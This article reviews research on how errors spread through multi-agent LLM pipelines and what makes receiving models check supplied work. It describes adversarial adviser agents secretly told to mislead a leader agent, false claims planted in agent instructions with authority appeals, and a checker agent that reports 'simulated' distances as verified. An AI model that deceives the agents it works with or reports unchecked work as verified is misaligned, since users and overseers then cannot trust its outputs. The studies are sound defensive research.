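A shorter pipeline of three agents was about as accurate as a direct call when there was no error. With the planted error, it retained only 0.04 to 0.23 of its accuracy when the problem was hidden, and 0.29 to 0.65 when the problem was shown.

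Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 21% when the error entered at the first agent, 20% at the second, 33% at the third and 2% at the fourth. This order doesn't match the survival formula, which predicts that an error does the least damage when it enters first, because it then has to pass the most agents. No later agent can correct an error in the last message, but at the earlier positions, having more agents downstream did not reliably raise accuracy.

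These results come from one kind of error and a fixed set of 120 problems. They are better evidence that agents need the original problem to recover than of how often a pipeline would fail in ordinary use.

### Predicting the damage from single agents

Testing every possible pipeline would be expensive. Yu and colleagues propose a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), published in November 2026, that predicts how far an error will spread from measurements of each agent. In their paired runs, a language model acting as judge scores how much the error changes each agent's input and output. REPA then fits two equations for each agent:

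- change in the agent's input = A × changes in the original material and in the messages it receives
- change in the agent's output = M × change in its input

In the simplest case, A and M are single numbers. An M of 0.8 means the agent passes on 80% of the change in its input. If A is 1 for every agent, a chain of three such agents passes on 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original change. This calculation resembles the survival formula, but it gives the size of the change rather than the probability that an error survives. If M is greater than 1, the agent amplifies the change. If the error reaches the last agent by two routes, REPA adds the products for the two routes.

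In the full model, A and M are tables of numbers because the judge scores four kinds of error: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. With tables, the model can represent one kind of error leading to another, for example when a false fact in the input leads an agent to misreport a source.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six workflows, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA ranked the conditions by how much the final output would change, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method, which predicts the final change directly from the original change without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

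REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten sets of questions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The model predicts how much the text changes, but not whether the final answer becomes wrong. The researchers checked their judge against two stronger models, but they note that this check does not validate the earlier scores behind the main predictions.

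REPA may be more useful for finding a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's role, REPA identified that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. Restoring the role prompt of the agent REPA selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

Agents that read the same false statement share a weakness, so they are not independent checkers, even if each works separately. When all agents received the same error, accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points with the largest Qwen model, which was the most accurate without errors. In one workflow where a smaller model's agents all exchanged messages, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

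### How a false claim becomes a consensus

In many teams, agents reply to one another, so an agent may see the same false claim several times. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *false consensus* as when the share of agents relying on a false claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count as relying on it.

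Their model treats each message as a chance to persuade. If *m* colleagues already rely on the claim and each persuades an agent with probability β, the agent adopts it with this probability:

adoption = 1 − (1 − β)^m

With β = 0.4, a single colleague passes on the error 40% of the time. The chance that at least one colleague does so rises to 64% with two colleagues and 78% with three. The mathematics is the same as in the survival formula, but here each additional agent makes the error more likely to spread. The model also includes a probability δ that an agent drops the claim in the next round. Xie and colleagues' fitted values of δ were at most 0.025, so agents that had adopted the claim rarely gave it up.

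The researchers then planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions in six popular agent frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, even though some of these teams included reviewers or quality testers.

In teams with a central coordinator, a claim spreads much further when it starts with the coordinator. In LangGraph, a claim planted with the coordinator reached all agents, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A coordinator can protect the rest of the team by not passing on a worker's mistake.

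The 100% figures partly reflect the authority of the instructions that carried the claim. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as a message, it infected the final output in less than 12% of runs, except in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, where the rate was 47%. Adding an appeal to authority, such as "per company policy", raised the rate to 85–100% in five frameworks and to 32–52% in CrewAI. A wrong number in a worked solution carries no such appeal, but the receiving agent often can't continue without a number, so it can't ignore the wrong one as it might ignore a notice.

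Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They cite the average number of polluted rounds before a correction, which was 1.0 for corrections at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the faulty material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly. It therefore doesn't show that late correction is harder, though it may well be, since rewriting makes false figures harder to detect and agents in debates often keep their wrong answers.

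### Advisers with a wrong formula

An error is more dangerous when another agent defends it. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave a leading agent an engineering problem and an adviser with secret instructions to mislead it. Both agents were GPT-4o mini. In the main problem, the leader had to calculate the pressure loss for water flowing slowly through a 10-metre pipe.

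The calculation depends on a friction factor. For this kind of flow, the factor is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, which describes how smoothly a fluid flows. The adviser insisted on 25 instead of 64. The Reynolds number here is about 1,000, so the correct factor is 0.064 and the pressure loss is 0.32 pascals. The adviser's formula gives 0.125 pascals.

The leader ended with the adviser's answer in 43.3% of trials, although its prompt warned it about misleading advice. Without the warning, it did so in every trial. When the prompt no longer asked for concise replies, the leader rejected the wrong formula in up to 87% of trials, compared with 47% before. The researchers suspect that longer replies gave it room to solve the problem first.

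Subtle errors misled the leader more often than obvious ones. In a problem about a bending beam, the leader rarely accepted a formula for a beam of a different shape, but it accepted a formula for the right shape turned on its side significantly more often. A slightly wrong division result misled it in half of the trials because it mistook the difference for rounding.

The order of speakers also mattered. With one honest and one misleading adviser, the leader was never misled when the honest adviser spoke first. When the misleading adviser spoke first, the leader was misled in 30% of trials in one of the paper's comparisons and 46.7% in another. With two misleading advisers and one honest one, the leader was misled in 0% of trials when the honest adviser spoke first and 26.7% when the honest adviser spoke second. Each figure comes from about 30 trials, so a true rate of up to about 12% could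 still produce a zero.

Adding more agents did not reliably help. Two misleading advisers misled the leader less often than one did, perhaps because they agreed too obviously. Teams of five or six often failed to reach a decision.

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini never gave the adviser's planted answer, but GPT-4o was still right only 62% of the time.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models are worse at stopping errors in groups. According to the paper, they write more persuasive justifications and reach near-total agreement with hardly any correction, while small models stay more independent. Wiesmeier and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. However, they tested a textbook formula that a strong model can check from memory, and agreement may be more dangerous when the agents can't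 check the answer that way.

### Do agents multiply errors 17 times?

Some papers on agent systems, including *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), state that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated ones by a factor of 4.4. *Biological Motifs* reports these figures alongside a theorem about the probability of failure. If each of *n* agents works on a separate part of a task and makes an error with probability *p*, and one error is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and three agents, this is 14.3%, or 2.9 times the risk for one agent. The team's risk can never be more than *n* times that of one agent, so a small team could not produce a factor of 17.2 in this way.

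The figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, finance and programming, and did not plant any errors. In *independent* teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In *centralized* teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In *decentralized* teams, agents debated with one another. *Hybrid* teams had a coordinator, and their agents also messaged one another directly.

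Kim and colleagues use two measures of error amplification. The *task-level* factor is a team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. The *trace-level* factor uses the text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The third column below is calculated from the success rates in the second.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
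|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

So the independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level factor.) The trace-level factor isn't a ratio of total work either, because the independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

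The trace-level factor by itself also had no detectable effect on performance in a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences between the teams better than the spread of errors does.

Their counts of factual errors are more relevant to copying. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and the independent teams made 4.6% more. The rate of numerical errors that build up over several steps was 18.3% in centralized and decentralized teams, 20.9–24.1% in single agents, and 26.4% in hybrid teams. Checking by other agents therefore seems to help somewhat with calculations, though a more complicated arrangement can cancel the benefit.

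### Errors in long runs

Planted errors show what can happen, but not where errors enter on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A Claude model read every run in full and recorded where the first harmful error entered, how it spread and whether it was noticed.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. The failed output typically followed after another 67% of the run. Most errors were wrong decisions (42%) or invented facts and results (26%). In another 11%, agents had misread or dropped information.

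In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of them. In 41, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

These numbers don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study included only failed runs. No human checked the records, although in runs that already had human labels, the model placed the error within one step of the label 59% of the time.

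Some failures had little to do with copied errors. A text search of 58 runs from one system found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. In 34 runs, the agents tried to recover, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of these attempts fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form.

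## What makes a receiving model check, and what does it cost?

A receiving model checks supplied work most reliably when the program that runs it requires a check. Even then, the model may never check the faulty value, may check it and miss the error, or may find the error and still answer wrongly. Requiring a review helps a model that hasn't checked, but not one that can't recognize the error or can't solve the problem without the faulty solution. Every remedy takes extra computation, and many also make the model discard correct work.

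### When the model doesn't check

In October 2026, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi compared four checking policies on 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved the problems with tools, and in some runs a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. The prompt included instructions to use the tools and not to calculate by hand, which may have discouraged checking.

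Under the first policy, the model submitted its answer without a required check. Under compulsory review, the program intercepted the first submission, instructed the model to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and had it submit again. The remaining policies gave the model an optional checker. In one, the checker was a fresh copy of the model that was given only the problem and the disputed result. In the other, the checker tested the result with a different operation, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

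| Policy | Haiku 4.5 with a corrupted result | Sonnet 5 with a corrupted result |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Compulsory review | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh copy | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional test by another operation | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

Both models scored 100% without review when the tools worked. When the tools were faulty, compulsory review brought both back to 100%, although with so few problems the improvement is statistically clear only for Haiku 4.5. The optional checkers made little difference because the models seldom called them. The models called the fresh copy in 7 of 54 runs and got the final answer right in all 7. They called the other checker in 19 of 55 runs and got it right in 18. These success rates may overstate how much the checkers help, since a model may call a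 checker mainly when a result already looks wrong.

To separate how often models check from how well checking works, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (share checked × accuracy when checked) + (share unchecked × accuracy when unchecked)

Here a check is any recalculation or cross-check, whether or not the model called the checker. With the optional fresh copy, the models checked in 37 of 54 runs and were right every time, but they were right in only 6 of the other 17. Overall accuracy was therefore about 80% (0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353). If the models had checked in 91% of runs, as they did under compulsory review, and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have been about 94%. This estimate is rough because the models chose when to check and may have skipped the runs in which the error was hardest to see.

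The perfect score under compulsory review may also overstate the benefit of review. In 11 of the 55 runs, the model repeated the same tool call and received the true value, because the program corrupted only one call per run. If the tool had stayed faulty and all 11 runs had failed, accuracy would have been 80%, just above the 77% without review. That is the worst case, since some models probably repeated the call because they had noticed the error.

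The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. In one run, the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Haiku 4.5 noted that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the expression and submitted 3 and 8. It could not have done this if the calculation had required the tool.

Under compulsory review, 3.2% of correct results were wrongly flagged as errors. These false alarms didn't spoil any final answer, but they matter more when errors are rare. If 1,000 values passed between agents and 1% were wrong, the same rate would produce about 32 false alarms, while at most 10 real errors would be caught.

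### When the check misses the error

A model may look for an error and not find it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* measures how often models name the first wrong step in a solution that contains a mistake. The table shows results for four of the six models, with and without a correct reference solution. In the last condition for each set of problems, the model first used the reference to rewrite the student's solution, changing only what was necessary and keeping the student's method.

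| Model | School problems: no reference | Reference | Rewritten solution | Harder problems: no reference | Reference | Rewritten solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 29% | 21% |

Choosing a step at random would be right 18% of the time on the school problems and 10% on the harder ones. A reference solution helped the first three models, but they still missed the right step in more than a third of the school problems. One difficulty is that two solutions can take different routes. In the paper's example, a student introduces an unknown and takes six steps, while the reference takes three, so the steps don't match. Rewriting the student's solution makes the first difference easier to see.

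Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on the school problems when it had the reference. It often left the student's wrong step in place and then added contradictory steps until the solution reached the reference answer. In one case, it did the step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

These scores are strict, because a model that names the step next to the error gets no credit. The models all date from 2024. Since every solution contained an error, the test doesn't measure whether a model would notice that something was wrong.

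Newer models have a related weakness when a solution ends in the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. A 3 meant flawless reasoning, and any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw.

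All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw in 25.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 51.6% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. In a similar test, 195 people in the United States solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flaws. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

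In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives the answer as 20 trucks, based on a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with a valid equation that it didn't contain.

The correct final answers seem to have misled the models. Sun, Yeo and colleagues took the flawed solutions that four smaller open models had accepted and raised each final answer by 1, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of the altered solutions. Replacing only the models' internal activations for the answer had a similar effect. According to an automatic analysis of the models' reasoning, they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it.

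This shortcut works well against many copied errors. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, all nine models gave the solution less than full marks at least 97.4% of the time. A receiver that solves the pen problem itself will get 1,024 and detect that 994 is wrong. But comparing answers fails if the problem is too hard for the receiver, or if a wrong intermediate value doesn't affect the answer but another agent later uses that value.

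The study's headline scores also don't directly measure how well models catch wrong numbers, because none of its four kinds of damage inserts a false result such as 17 × 24 = 398. Models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people performed close to chance on them, perhaps because a reader can easily fill the gap and may not consider it a flaw.

### When the model finds the error but doesn't recover

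Finding the error is sometimes enough for a model to recover. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi had a model restart the problem after it explicitly detected a corrupted tool result, it reached the right answer in all 81 runs that they could grade. On harder problems, models given a complete failed draft often answered wrongly even after rejecting it. For these cases, Cheng and colleagues tested methods that clean the draft and one that trains the model to start again.

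#### Cleaning the draft

In *revision*, the model rewrites the draft to improve it before using it. In *filtering*, the model first writes a general strategy without the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that seem correct and useful for that strategy. The table shows accuracy on the science questions in GPQA. The figures for the uncleaned draft come from runs without an instruction to check it, because the final step after cleaning had no such instruction either.

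| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, revised | Wrong draft, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Nemotron-32B | 67% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 23% | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 19% | 25% | 45% |

Filtering brought these models to within 4 points of their accuracy without a draft. Revision helped less, probably because the wrong draft still influenced the model while it was rewriting. On the HMMT 2025 competition, however, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy only from 42% to 46%, while revision raised it to 62%, slightly above the 59% it reached without a draft. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA after filtering fell from 58% with one wrong draft to 32% with two.

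Both methods at least double the computation. If the draft is wrong, deleting it would restore the model's solo accuracy with less computation, so cleaning it is worthwhile only if that preserves something useful. Cleaning may have done so for Nemotron-32B, which scored 92% on HMMT 2025 with a filtered wrong draft and 80% with no draft, but the extra computation could also explain the gain.

#### Training the model to start again

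Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples meant to teach it when to discard a draft and when to reuse its answer. In half of them, the draft was wrong, and the example text identified the error and then solved the problem without referring to the draft. In the other half, the draft was correct, and the text confirmed this and reused the draft's answer.

| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft: before → after | Correct draft: before → after | Break-even share of wrong drafts |
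|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 93% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 81% |

Training greatly improved the model's accuracy with wrong drafts on AIME 2024, but only slightly on the other three competitions. With correct drafts, its accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points on all four. On the two AIME sets, this left its accuracy close to that of the original model with no draft, so it had lost nearly all the benefit of being given a correct one.

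The last column, calculated from the others, is the loss on correct drafts divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on wrong drafts. On HMMT 2025, for example, the loss is 27.7 points and the gain is 6.6, so the trained model would do better overall only if more than 81% of the drafts were wrong. In most pipelines, far fewer drafts are wrong, so this kind of training would lower accuracy.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. This raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.0 points when the model was given a wrong draft.

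### Does training on planted errors help?

Researchers can also put errors into the training prompts and reward the model for answering correctly anyway. Nam and colleagues did this with three small instruct models. They report that accuracy was 43% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary reinforcement learning when the tests placed mistakes in the assistant's earlier turns, and 60% higher when the mistake came from the user. The table shows how much these gains depend on the model and the test. They trained the models in the first five rows on ARC, a set of school science questions, and the model in the last row on ToMBench, which tests reasoning about what people think and feel.

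| Model and test | No error, untrained | User error, untrained | User error, ordinary training | User error, trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 91.4% | 71.6% | 14.4% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 28.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 45.1% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 40.9% | 36.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 65.7% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
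| Qwen3-4B, ToMBench | 57.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 67.0% |

Qwen2.5-3B recovered completely on ARC. Its 77-point lead over ordinary training overstates the improvement, because ordinary training had made the model much worse, and the gain over the untrained model is 20 points. The same model hardly recovered on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of knowledge questions. Qwen3-4B gained a lot on ToMBench but nothing on the two knowledge tests.

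Some of the improvement may come from models learning never to choose the suggested answer. With three assistant mistakes in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 3.5% on GPQA before training and 33.8% after. The untrained model scored only 13.6% even with no mistakes in the prompt. A model that ruled out the suggestion and guessed among the other three options would score about 33%. The main results don't include tests with correct suggestions, so they don't show whether the trained models learned to check a suggestion or merely to reject it.

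#### Why a model may correct planted errors but not its own

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025) reported a more negative result with a different method. The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A program inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the solutions. Each error was followed by a fixed sentence admitting a mistake and then by the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but the training did not reward them for writing the error.

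Accuracy in multiplication was less than 5 points higher than in models trained only on correct solutions. Accuracy in Sudoku was about 10 points higher for the Qwen and Llama models and no higher for Gemma.

The models had learned to handle planted errors much better than natural errors, the ones that models make themselves. After a planted error in a multiplication, Qwen admitted a mistake in 100% of cases and corrected it in 99%. When the errors came from an otherwise identical Qwen model trained only on correct solutions, it admitted a mistake in 78% of cases and corrected it in 40%. In a quarter of its failed corrections, it repeated the same wrong step. The drop in admissions was larger in Sudoku, where Qwen admitted 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones.

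Unrealistic planted errors can't fully explain this, because the program could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own multiplication errors. The researchers attribute this to a remaining difference in when the errors occur. The program inserts errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, while the model's own errors occur at steps it finds difficult. Even if the model notices one of its own errors, it may well get the same wrong result when it tries again.

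The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they seem. Both trained models to handle planted errors, and both succeeded when the test errors resembled the training errors. Nam and colleagues also found that their gains didn't reliably carry over to conversations in which a model had to correct its own earlier attempts. The training methods may also matter. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for any route to the right answer, including ignoring the suggestion, whereas the December study taught one fixed form of correction. But the studies used different tasks and models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

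The same limit may apply to Tsui's training on reasoning texts, since most of the test errors there also came from outside the model. In a pipeline, this limit matters most when the upstream agent is a copy of the receiver, because training on planted errors helps least with the errors that a copy makes.

### Checking each result before reusing it

A pipeline can also check each intermediate result before any later agent sees it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple procedure for doing this. At each step, the model generates results one at a time until a checker accepts one or the model reaches a fixed number of attempts. The pipeline then continues with the accepted result, or stops if there is none.

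Suppose a model gets a step right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. On any attempt, the pipeline accepts a right result with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Of the accepted results, 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or 5.3%, are wrong.

More attempts don't change that 5.3%. They only make it less likely that the pipeline runs out of attempts without accepting anything. With three attempts, that probability is 0.24³, or 1.4%. If *ρ* is the probability that the checker rejects an attempt, *α* the share of accepted results that are wrong, *R* the number of attempts allowed and *N* the number of steps, the chance that every step ends with a right result is:

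[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

For ten steps with the values above, this is about 51%. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to 58%. To reach 95%, fewer than about 0.5% of the accepted results could be wrong, so the pipeline needs a better checker, not more attempts. (The formula assumes that every step has the same rates. The chance of a right final answer could be higher if a later step repaired an earlier error.)

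The total compute rises with the compute per attempt, including the check, and falls as the checker accepts more results. In the example, each step takes about 1.3 attempts. If a check takes as much compute as generating a result, the whole chain takes at most about 2.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The unchecked chain would get all ten steps right only 11% of the time, so checking is worth the extra compute here. It wouldn't be if the model already got nearly every step right. A stricter checker may let fewer errors through, but it usually takes more compute or rejects more correct results.

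The paper's experiments don't show that reuse saves computation. In one, models solved pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, one after the other. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases when the prompt left out the first problem's solution, 57.2% when it included the first answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. Because the problems were unrelated, the first answer could hardly have helped with the second problem. The prompts also contained different instructions, which are a more likely explanation for the 21-point difference between the first two results.

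Because the problems were unrelated, a wrong first answer also did no obvious harm. Keeping the answers that most attempts agreed on, rather than those that matched the answer key, changed success on the second problem by at most 1.6 points for any of the eight models. In a real chain, such as the pen problem, accepting a wrong value at the first step would make everything after it wrong.

### Asking a question at the handoff

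Questioning only doubtful handoffs can add much less overhead than checking every result. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. The small model first learned from a larger model's examples, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded questions that resolved a problem and penalized unnecessary ones.

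Lin and colleagues first classified the errors in messages between agents in 824 execution logs. In 36.8% of these errors, an agent had passed on a wrong or malformed value. In 29.1%, information was missing, and in 27.3%, the agents used a name or reference inconsistently. In the remaining 6.8%, the task had gone to an unsuitable agent. Only the first group corresponds closely to copied errors, so asking questions at handoffs may also help with problems that a recalculation would not fix.

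The small model raised average accuracy on five tests by 3.3 to 3.5 points in four multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o-mini. The "up to 4.69%" in the paper's abstract comes from using GPT-5 to ask the questions. The table compares the options in one of the systems on school word problems, with the time for the system without questions set at 100.

| Model that asks the questions | Accuracy | Time | Extra cost |
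|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100 | 0% |
| Small trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 94.9% | 108 | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.6% | 118 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 129 | 34.0% |

GPT-5 was only 0.2 points more accurate than the small model but added about seven times as much cost. The small model's 1.6-point improvement is itself uncertain, because its score varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

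Lin and colleagues also report that after one question, the small model saw no need for another in 75.4% of the problems with wrong values and 82.5% of those with missing information. They count these problems as resolved, but the values could still be wrong. If an agent has calculated 17 × 24 as 398, it may confirm 398 when asked. A question that makes it write out the multiplication is more likely to expose the error.

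Lin and colleagues didn't plant errors, so their results can't be converted into a change in copy rate. If a pipeline hides the original problem from the receiver, showing it again is probably a better first step than having the receiver ask a question. Bu and colleagues roughly doubled one pipeline's retained accuracy this way, with about 7% more tokens. Asking is still useful when the receiver has the problem but lacks something only the upstream agent knows, such as which document a figure came from.
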